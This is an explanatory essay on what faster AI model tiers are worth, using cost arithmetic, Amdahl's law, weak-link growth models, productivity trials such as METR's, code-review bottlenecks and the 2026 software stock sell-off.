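IBM's programming center in Portsmouth, England, tested what a team does with the time it saves. It gave each programmer on one project their own terminal and cut the response time from 2.3 seconds to 0.84. The center's usual method gave an estimate of 30.8 months of programmer time, but the project took 18.7 and finished four weeks early. According to Doherty and Thadhani, the programmers explored a wider range of solutions than usual. Testers then found 3.0 faults per hundred units of program size, compared with 6.9 on the team's previous project.

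This evidence comes from one team, compared with a forecast and with its own earlier work. The private terminals may have helped as much as the speed. Still, the drop in faults is hard to explain if the programmers were just rushing, and it fits the idea that they used the time to try more things.

Whether speed is the best way to get more attempts depends on whether each attempt can use what was learned from the last. Suppose a team has eight hours to fix a fault with Fable 5.2, and each attempt takes 200,000 tokens and has a 10 per cent chance of success.

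| | Attempts in 8 hours | Cost if all run | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, standard speed | 8 | $64 | 57% |
| One copy, fast mode | 21 | $336 | 89% |
| Three copies, standard speed | 24 | $192 | 92% |

If the attempts are independent, three slow copies beat one fast copy at a little over half the cost. Suppose instead that the fix needs twelve corrections in a row, and the team can find each one only after testing the one before. The work then takes about 11 hours at standard speed, however many copies the team runs. Fast mode cuts that to about four and a half hours, which lets the team meet the deadline for an extra $96.

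Harris, writing for Nvidia, also gives repetition as the main reason to pay for Ultrafast, because an agent writes code, runs it, checks the result and decides what to do next, and Ultrafast saves time in each cycle.

Users can now shorten such loops more cheaply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a feature that lets a user correct the model while it is still working, without losing the finished part. Someone who spots a mistake after three minutes no longer has to wait an hour for the rest of a wrong answer, so a fast model has less of an advantage over a slow one that accepts corrections midway.

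### An answer before the situation changes

Sometimes an answer loses its value all at once rather than by a steady sum per hour. If a shopper leaves a site after ten seconds, an answer in the eleventh second is worth nothing. In such cases, the extra value of a faster answer is the amount at stake multiplied by the chance that it arrives in time and the slower one does not. Speed has no value of this kind if both answers would be in time or both would be late.

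Suppose a shop's AI assistant reads 5,000 tokens about its products and writes a 500-token reply. On Fable 5.2, fast mode cuts the writing time from about 8 seconds to 3 and adds 6 cents to the cost. If the shop earns $20 on an order, it needs three extra sales for every thousand answers to cover that cost. During an outage, a shop that loses $5,000 for every hour offline could spend $8 to come back online 33 minutes sooner and save about $2,800, provided the repair is waiting on the model's output.

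In most of the uses that OpenAI named when it previewed Ultrafast in August, an answer loses value if it comes late. A model can read logs and recent code changes to find the cause of a failure during the outage. It can assess a suspicious transaction, resolve a customer's problem during a phone call, or answer a question about stock before the shopper gives up. OpenAI's own engineers use it during outages to work out what to check next and to prepare a fix, but they still make the decisions and deploy the fix themselves. Researchers are the exception, since faster answers let them run more rounds of experiments in a day, but the answers don't lose value while they wait.

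Jane Street, a trading firm, was one of Ultrafast's early customers. John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants there, praised Ultrafast for helping developers concentrate and get more done alongside the model. He did not mention trading, where a head start can be worth a great deal.

OpenAI picked these customers. *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says that OpenAI evaluates applicants by "workload fit and availability" and invites them to describe where delays cause problems, so we would expect the companies it admitted to find speed useful. Their accounts show that such uses exist, but not how common they are among businesses, and OpenAI gave no figures for sales saved or outages shortened.

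Alderson, a developer with a background in making software fast, knows of nobody who uses the fast versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for daily work, because of the price. This evidence covers only one person's acquaintances, but they were not selected for an interest in speed.

### Work that gains little

Nobody is waiting for a task that runs in the background. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises customers not to use Fast mode for large data jobs or work that can finish at any time, because such work often doesn't need the speed. The advice is partly about protecting capacity, but it also discourages customers from paying double the price.

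For this sort of work, the break-even rule applies in reverse and gives the smallest discount for which the buyer would wait longer. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's discount for waiting up to eight hours takes $3.20 off the cost of the 200,000-token chain. A company that doesn't need the result until morning should accept it, since Fast mode would cost more than three times the discounted price for an answer that nobody would read overnight.

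Reading speed also limits how much a faster answer helps. Shneiderman describes an experiment in which L. H. Miller doubled the speed of text on a screen from 120 to 240 characters per second for 36 experienced users who were looking up information. They finished no sooner, apparently because they couldn't read any faster. A token is about four characters of English, so those rates are roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second, the range of today's standard tiers.

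In another of these experiments, Bevan gave 24 people an on-screen lesson with the text displayed at different speeds. They finished sooner at 60 characters per second than at 10 or 15, but they made the most errors at 60 and liked it least. In a second trial, at 480 characters per second, the screen filled in two or three seconds. Eight people rated that speed the best because they could read at their own pace, while another eight rated it the worst because they felt rushed, even though they knew they didn't have to hurry.

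Alderson, who mostly skims, estimates that a model writes faster than the reader can read at about 100 tokens per second, and finds anything above 200 almost unnerving. Alderson calls this a rough limit because models now spend much of their time on reasoning that the user never sees. A fast tier can therefore be worth its price for a one-paragraph answer if the model has to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning first. It is worth much less for a long report that a person will read in full.

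### Fast models that make more mistakes

People who have to work faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Blix, in *Does AI Work?*, gives the example of deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Most readers do this almost perfectly until the time allowed becomes very short. Blix argues that AI changes the trade-off by making low-quality work much cheaper, while it does little for high-quality work and may even make it more expensive. Blix supports this with sketched curves and no measurements.

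The Fast and Ultrafast tiers run the same model as standard, so the buyer gets speed without a weaker model. A buyer who gets speed by switching to a smaller model does give up some quality. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI describes as close to GPT-6 Astra for complex work, costs about as much on Ultrafast as Astra does at standard speed, so the buyer can have the slightly weaker model's answer sooner or the stronger model's answer later. The difference in time may be smaller than the speeds suggest, because OpenAI found that Astra got better results in several tests with substantially fewer tokens.

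Which model finishes first depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a strong model needs 20 minutes per attempt and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a weak one needs 5 minutes and succeeds half the time. If a program can check each result instantly, the weak model takes 10 minutes on average to produce a correct result and the strong one takes 22. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each attempt, the weak model takes 50 minutes on average and the strong one takes 44. The person also spends an average of 40 minutes checking the weak model's work, compared with 22 for the strong model's.

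Alderson's experience fits this. When only the largest models were good enough, Alderson soon spent any time saved by a faster one redoing its broken work. By mid-2026, Alderson considered models at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 good enough for most daily tasks, and went back to Opus from the more capable Fable because Fable felt slow. For tasks that models at that level can handle, buyers can get speed without paying a premium. Alderson found companies serving GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model, at speeds from under 30 to 129 tokens per second, with prices starting at about 5 per cent of Opus's.

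The arithmetic above is also correct only if someone catches every mistake. A wrong answer that passes the check adds the cost of any damage it does later, and a model that fails half the time gives the checker many more chances to miss a mistake.

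## How much sooner does a whole job finish?

A faster model shortens only the steps it performs. Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a new feature, and the job takes ten working hours from request to release. The model writes code for six of those hours, and the programmer spends the other four reading, testing and releasing it. At 14 times the standard speed, the most that OpenAI advertises for Ultrafast, the model's six hours shrink to 26 minutes. The programmer still needs four hours, so the whole job takes 4 hours 26 minutes, about 2.3 times as fast as before.

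### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the general argument in 1967, about computers that split their work among several processors. Count the length of the whole job as 1, and let p be the share of it that becomes s times faster. The rest of the job still takes 1 − p. The faster share used to take p and now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

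In the example, p is 0.6 and s is 14, so the speedup is 1/(0.4 + 0.043), or about 2.3. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 here. A model that wrote the code instantly would save only another 26 minutes.

The whole job speeds up more when the model takes over more of the steps. Suppose it also does three of the programmer's four hours of reading and testing, and needs three hours for them at standard speed. Its share of the job rises to 90 per cent, and at 14 times standard speed the feature is ready after 1 hour 39 minutes. The table gives the speedup of the whole job for different shares.

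| Model's share of the job | Model 2.5 times faster | Model 14 times faster | Model instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 12.4 | 100 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 14 | no limit |

Automating the other steps therefore makes a faster model more valuable. Going from 2.5 to 14 times the speed makes the job 1.4 times faster if the model does 60 per cent of it, and 2.8 times faster if the model does 90 per cent. A firm whose staff check everything by hand gains little from the fastest tier, much less than one that trusts automated checks.

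The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but they can take longer because work piles up in front of them. Suppose a reviewer can check ten changes a day, and changes arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average change spends 1/(10 − arrivals per day) days in review. That is a fifth of a day when five changes arrive daily and one day when nine do. At ten or more, the queue grows without limit. So a faster AI model can make review take five times as long, even though the reviewer checks more changes each day.

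### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy's output as the product of many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. With the tasks sorted into two groups, the formula is

Y = (a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + b × Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, X and Z are the amounts of the two kinds of task, and a and b are their weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti's main assumption is that σ is below 1, and they set it at 0.3. Every task is then essential, and output stays finite even if X is infinite, because Z limits it. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links".

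If σ is exactly one half, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(a/X + b/Z), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. In general, if machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share c of the economy's costs, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if σ is one half, and by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinitely productive machines for all work that a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. These machines would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is one half, and to 3.4 times its old level if σ is three quarters.

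The answer thus depends heavily on a number that economists can only estimate. The calculation also counts the replaced office workers as idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of almost half.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time. They estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in US business productivity since 1950 would not have happened if firms had stopped moving new tasks from people to machines that year, because the weak links would have limited the gains from better machines for the old tasks. In their simulations of the future, research also becomes more automated, and its discoveries further improve the machines. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its present trend. If all machines improve as fast as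 those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

They estimated which tasks machines took over by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. If the automation rate from ChatGPT's answers is halved, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

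Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links. Jones often notes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive (Conversable Economist, 2026). The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because it expects automation sooner. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, summarized in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The dispute is therefore mostly about how soon machines will take over the last few tasks.

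### Three imaginary companies

A very large speedup seems most plausible in AI research, because copies of a model could do the research. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland tried to estimate the gain by comparing three imaginary AI companies that use the same total computing power.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
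|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | all at the median of a leading AI company | like a leading AI company that hired quickly | all at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

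The 50 years stand for one calendar year in which 200,000 AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that speed.

Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. The automated company differs from the normal one by about as much in the other direction, so automation should speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks slower staff would cripple a laboratory but faster staff would barely help has to explain why the returns to faster thinking run out at exactly human speed.

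The staff numbers allow for the difficulty of coordinating large groups. If five times as many people do 5^0.7 times as much work, and 50 times as many people in the much larger company do only 50^0.3 times as much, each increase in staff roughly triples the work done.

By Amdahl's law, a twentyfold gain is possible only if less than 5 per cent of research time is spent on work that better and faster researchers can't shorten. Experiments take computing power, and all three companies have the same amount. The estimate therefore depends on whether researchers who think faster can learn more from the same computing power.

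Readers challenged this in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One pointed out that each researcher in the slow company would have 625,000 GPUs, while current research methods suit a company with far fewer per researcher. A company that had always had that many would have developed other methods, such as training runs that finish in a day. The slow company looks hopeless partly because its methods were developed for different conditions, so it is a poor guide to how much the automated company would gain. This seems the most damaging objection, since the tenfold figure depends on a guess about how badly the slow company would do. The post itself concedes that a week is a harsher limit for human workers than a year.

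Another reader argued that the scarce resource is experiments close to the size of the largest models, because many ideas that work on small models fail on big ones, and only more computing power makes more big experiments possible. Greenblatt replied that the automated company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. Greenblatt estimated that this model would use about 1,000 times less training computation, a loss equal to a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which a company making 20 years' worth of progress in one year could make up.

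A third reader thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one, because many of a thousand research groups would find the same ideas. Greenblatt answered that even under a harsh penalty for parallel work, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to making them about five times as fast. He added that the AI researchers are also 50 times as fast, so on these assumptions speed contributes far more than numbers do.

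The symmetry argument is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain the gain would be small. But it includes no measurements, and Greenblatt says a confident answer would require experiments that vary the amount of labor.

### Controlled trials

Trials of software work have compared working with AI to working without it, but none has compared a fast model with a slow version of the same one. In the best-known trial, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19 per cent longer, although they believed they had been faster, as Dubach recounts. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so its results apply mostly to the tools of that period.

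METR began a follow-up study in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges include zero effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one who did submit tasks finished none of those randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6 per cent speedup overall and 25 per cent for the programmer who gained most.

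Larger trials found bigger gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26 per cent, mostly among junior staff, in a randomized trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company.

These trials measure the programmer's own time, which can differ greatly from the time it takes to finish the job. Some of METR's programmers found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran. An agent that takes three hours while its user does other work may save a lot of labor without finishing the task any sooner.

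### More changes, slower review

Company records do include time spent waiting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they are added to the product.

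Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among co-workers over the same months, and attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use. The rest of the rise came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and their data can't separate the effect of better AI models from other causes. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, and the lightest users gained nothing. The gain was 44 per cent in newer code but only 12 per cent in code that predated 2022, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

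The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so it had to change how it reviewed them. The share that a person looked at fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Even so, the time from first draft to final decision increased across the company. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took 22 per cent longer than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

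So the company finished about twice as many pieces of work per developer, but the typical piece took longer, as the queue arithmetic predicts when writing speeds up and review doesn't. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold, so the company spent about 12 times as much on the tool per pull request.

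Code quality at this company did not obviously suffer. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they did not have to fix AI-written changes unusually often in the two weeks after release. He and colleagues warn that these checks miss damage that takes longer to appear, and that the company was close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code.

Data from more companies look worse. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Developers completed 66 per cent more epics (large pieces of work made up of many tasks), but bugs per developer rose by 54 per cent, the median review took five times as long, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Refactoring, a newsletter that analyzed the same data, reports that teams released software 12 per cent less often per week and that 26 per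 cent more tasks sat untouched for a week or longer. Faros sells software for tracking such problems, and its records can't show how much of the change AI caused. But like the records of He and colleagues, they indicate that the delay has moved from writing code to checking and releasing it.

### Forty-five times as much code

In the third quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as the average for 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's revised filing for its stock market listing. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added in September. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites Google's statement that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, and says that agents at the payments company Stripe complete over 1,300 pull requests a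 week that contain no human-written code.

If writing code took 60 per cent of an engineer's working time in 2024, then producing 45 times as much code in the same time would speed up a whole project only 2.4-fold, even if each line were as useful as before.

The lines probably aren't as useful as before, either. When code was expensive, engineers wrote the most valuable programs first, and cheap code lets them add programs that weren't worth the trouble. If each doubling of the amount of code raised its total value by a fifth, 45 times as much code would be worth about 2.7 times as much. A model can also write a longer program than the job needs, or code that an engineer throws away the next day, and engineers have to maintain every line that stays. Once a company rewards a count, its employees can raise it without doing more useful work. He and colleagues found little sign of that at the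 company they studied, where pull requests got larger and the number of new features doubled, but they caution that their checks don't show what the added code was worth.

Anthropic's measures of its research are much lower than its measure of code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September 2026 estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed by the company said they were 50 per cent more productive, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. That survey is a year old and relies on self-reports, which METR's first trial showed can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. The gap may narrow, since Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it is close to drastically faster progress.

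### Delays outside the firm

A firm can buy a faster model and reorganize its own reviews, but it can't make its customers work faster. Suppose a software company builds a product for a bank in 10 weeks, the bank's security and purchasing departments take 6 weeks to approve it, and training the bank's staff takes another 4. If the company builds it ten times faster, the bank has it working after 11 weeks instead of 20, a speedup of 1.8. When a regulator requires a long trial, as with medicines, a faster model can shorten an even smaller share of the job.

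Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages, which are inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the years-long process in which people and organizations adopt those products and rearrange their work. New models can appear every month without speeding up the later stages, which depend on habits, laws and the redesign of whole organizations. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after the first power stations to bring large gains in factory productivity, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from electric motors.

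Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that gains on single tasks don't automatically become measurable gains for firms, since much depends on what else the firms invest in. The company that He and colleagues studied fits this description, since it had every advantage and still took ten months to double its number of pull requests.

Before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) had considered the objection that automation will be slow. It rates the objection among the more compelling ones but concludes that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, raising the automated share of a job from 50 to 51 per cent lifts the greatest possible speedup from 2 to 2.04 times, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent lifts it from 50 to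 100 times. Slow, steady automation could therefore bring decades of modest gains and then a very fast rise.

This reply concerns only the end of the process, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about everything before it. AI might also shorten the delays. At the company with the doubling target, AI reviewers overtook human ones within months, which is quick for a change in how a firm controls quality. But that company could change its own rules, while a software company can't skip its customer's security review or a government's approval.

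### The effect on the whole economy

US productivity has grown faster since late 2022, but economists can connect little of the increase to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) is a Federal Reserve staff study completed mostly in June. It judged that AI had had a small effect on productivity so far and that the pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI. It also found that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the national increase.

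Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI use is widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive. The executives may be too optimistic, or the gains may be real but not yet reflected in revenue. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed think the second explanation is possible. Fortune (2026) quotes them comparing the present with the mid-1990s, when a productivity boom from computers and the internet had begun but was visible only in retrospect. Economists in a World Economic Forum survey expected most sectors to wait another two years for notable gains, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

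In the most recent assessment, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman believes that AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He gives larger figures for spending. Building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying rise in the stock market, but neither figure includes any gain from using AI.

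The weak-links formula also predicts a small effect at this stage. With σ at one half, doubling the output of the software industry, which makes up 2 per cent of GDP, raises GDP by about 1 per cent. Spread over two years, that would add half a percentage point to annual growth, which is easy to miss among the ordinary fluctuations in productivity figures.

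## What happens to software companies when code takes minutes to write?

Software companies sell what AI now writes fastest, so they are an early test of how cheap, quick code affects prices and profits. In early 2026, many investors decided the effect would be bad. Their reasoning starts from software's unusual costs.

### Expensive to write, nearly free to copy

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year writing and improving a program, and that each customer costs it another $500 for computers and support. If F is the yearly cost of writing, N the number of customers and c the cost of serving one more, then

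cost per customer = F/N + c

Each customer costs the company $100,500 a year if it has 100 customers, and $1,500 if it has 10,000. The price has to recover the cost of writing the program, so the company needs a lot of customers and sells them all the same one. Most software companies now rent out their programs online for a regular fee, which is called software as a service, or SaaS. They usually charge per user, and one user's license is called a "seat".

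If customers will pay $2,000 a year, this company needs 6,667 of them to break even, or 667 if AI cuts the cost of writing the software by 90%. New sellers could then serve much smaller markets. At the extreme, a program that costs a few dollars to write is worth making for a single customer, who can make it without a seller.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, use the term disposable software for a small program that someone makes for a temporary need and then throws away. For such programs, speed can matter more than price. Suppose an accountant has to match two lists of payments before a meeting in an hour, and doing it by hand would take two hours. If writing and testing a matching program takes 200,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, an agent running at 50 tokens per second would take about 67 minutes and miss the meeting. At 750 tokens per second, it would finish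 in about 4 minutes.

AI also raises the cost of serving each user, which software companies used to ignore. Serving one more user of an ordinary program costs almost nothing, but a program with an AI assistant uses tokens every time someone asks it a question. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard prices, a question that involves reading 5,000 tokens and writing 500 costs 6 cents. An employee who asks ten such questions every working day costs the seller $150 a year, and one who asks a hundred costs $1,500. If the seller charges $600 a year per seat, it loses $900 on the heavy user.

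Klein and Wieczorek expect this to push sellers from flat fees towards charging per use or per result. Cheaper tokens may not remove the pressure, because models tend to use more tokens for reasoning as the price falls. But sellers can send easy questions to small models, which cost a tiny fraction as much, so the pressure should be strongest where customers need the best model for most of their questions.

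### Build or buy?

Klein and Wieczorek argue that AI can reverse the old rule that renting a program costs less than hiring engineers to write and maintain one. Suppose a firm with 100 office workers rents a customer records program at $50 per person per month, or $60,000 a year. It could have an agent build a replacement. If the agent needs 50 chains of 200,000 output tokens, including failed attempts, the output costs $400 on Fable 5.2, and rereading stored text adds about $100.

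The firm's staff still have to specify the program, check it and transfer the old records, which takes 300 hours at $100 an hour. After that, maintenance takes 100 hours a year with AI and 400 without it. Hosting and security tests cost $10,000 a year. A serious failure or data leak would cost $500,000, and the chance of one each year is 2 per cent with the firm's own program and 0.5 per cent with the rented one. The table spreads the cost of the first version over three years and assumes that programmers would need 2,000 hours to write it by hand.

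| Cost per year | Rent | Build by hand | Build with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $60,000 | – | – |
| Writing the first version | – | $66,700 | $170 |
| Specifying, checking, moving records | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Maintenance or administration | $5,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Hosting and security tests | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected cost of failures and leaks | $2,500 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
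| Total | $67,500 | $136,700 | $40,170 |

Building by hand costs twice as much as renting, and building with AI costs 40 per cent less. Tokens account for less than half a per cent of the cost of building with AI. Fast mode would add $170 a year and cut the agent's writing time from 46 hours to about 19, but the staff would still have to put in their 300 hours before anyone could use the program.

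The result depends on maintenance and risk. If AI did nothing to reduce maintenance, building would cost $70,170 a year and the firm should keep renting. It should also keep renting if the yearly chance of a serious failure is above 7.5 per cent, which could easily happen at a firm that checks its code carelessly. Alderson tried a coding agent at 2,000 tokens per second and found it very tempting to accept everything it produced, with terrible results.

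Smaller firms pay less for software subscriptions, but building their own software costs them almost as much as it costs larger firms. A firm with fewer than about 55 office workers should therefore rent. This suggests that software companies with large customers have more to fear from homemade programs than those with small ones, though large customers also tend to have more complicated needs and more to lose from a leak.

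The seller can also cut its price. At $27 per person per month instead of $50, renting would cost the firm in the example no more than building. The seller can probably afford this, because it spreads its costs over many customers and also uses AI to write code. So a software company could lose almost half its revenue from a customer who keeps renting, and that loss would not show up in a count of cancellations.

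Programmers disagree about how far this goes. In comments on an essay by the programmer Kent Beck, one reader repeated the old saying that writing the code was never the greatest cost. Another warned that more junk code means more bugs to fix. A third expected AI to take over standard websites and simple database programs, and expected cheap code to increase demand for large, complex software. The table is consistent with all three, since complex programs need much more checking and maintenance than simple ones.

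### The cost of errors

The expected cost of failures in the table is a small version of an argument that Klein and Wieczorek make about all work by AI agents. They write the cost of having an agent carry out an action a as

MC(a) = C_compute(a) + E[r(a) × p(a)]

MC is the marginal cost, the cost of doing the task one more time. C_compute is the price of the computing, r is the damage if the action goes wrong, and p is the chance that it does. E is the expected value, the average over many actions.

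Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices. The computing costs 6 cents per invoice, and one payment in a thousand goes wrong, at an average cost of $2,000. The expected damage is $2 per invoice, so the marginal cost is $2.06. Free computing would lower that to $2.00. If the invoices and the damage were ten times as large, the marginal cost would be about $20. For signing contracts, settling trades or filing documents with a regulator, Klein and Wieczorek think the expected damage exceeds the cost of computing by orders of magnitude.

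They compare this cost to an insurance premium, which grows with the value of the transaction and does not halve every 18 months, so they conclude that the cost per task has a permanent floor. They also expect some mid-sized firms to survive as "trust boutiques", which let agents do the work and charge clients for taking responsibility for mistakes.

Cheap computing alone can't make important work free, but "permanent" is too strong. If agents improved until one payment in ten thousand went wrong, the expected damage would fall from $2 to 20 cents, and a competing insurer would lower its premium to match. People also make mistakes when they pay invoices, so this cost existed before AI, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk would lower it.

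Klein and Wieczorek measure neither r nor p, and they founded a company, Mantix, that builds infrastructure for firms using agents. Their formula is still useful for asking who pays for errors. A firm that builds its own program bears the whole loss when the program fails, while a firm that rents one can shift some of the loss to the seller by contract. The seller can spread that loss over its customers, but only to a limited extent, because a fault in a shared program can hit all of them on the same day.

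Faster AI lets an agent take more actions before anyone notices a fault, so total damage can rise even though the expected damage per action stays the same. If a fault sends 1 per cent of payments to the wrong account and goes unnoticed for an hour, an agent that pays 100 invoices an hour makes one wrong payment, while an agent 14 times as fast makes 14.

### The sell-off of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, and on 30 January added plug-ins that automate legal, sales, marketing and data analysis tasks. By the following Tuesday, some investors were calling the plug-ins the main cause of a widening sell-off, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

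One of the tools reviews contracts and drafts standard legal replies. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell more than 17 per cent that day, as Marchese reported in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. Yet Anthropic told users on its website to have licensed attorneys review all output, according to The Edge Singapore. Shares in video-game companies had dropped the week before, when Google's parent company began releasing Project Genie, a tool that creates game-like worlds from text or images.

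Traders called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse". *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) attributes it to fear that companies would use AI to build their own programs more cheaply. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) adds the fear that AI would let customers employ fewer people and so need fewer seats, which would reduce the revenue of sellers that charge per seat even if no customer left.

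| Date in 2026 | Shares | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Thomson Reuters | down more than 17% in a day |
| Late January to April | S&P 500 software and services index | down more than 26% |
| 23 July | The same sector, since 1 January | down 22% |
| 6 October | The same index, since 1 January | up 5% |
| 29 October | ServiceNow | down more than 24% in a day |
| Late November | S&P 500 software shares, since 1 January | slightly down |
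| 2 December | Salesforce | down more than 10% after hours |

The July figure comes from 财联社's *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026), a Chinese report that also describes a 24 per cent rebound the following month. Individual companies varied widely around the late November average. Emily Herbert of the Financial Times reports in هيربرت (2026), *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic edition of the article, that Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30 per cent for the year and Intuit was down 58 per cent. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72 and 89 per cent.

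Share prices are a poor measure of harm already done, because they depend on profits many years ahead. A standard rule of thumb values a company at

price = yearly profit / (return investors require − expected growth)

If investors require 9 per cent a year and expect profits to grow by 4 per cent, the company is worth 20 times its profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 2.2 per cent, then even if the company has lost no customers, its price falls by 26 per cent, about as much as the index lost.

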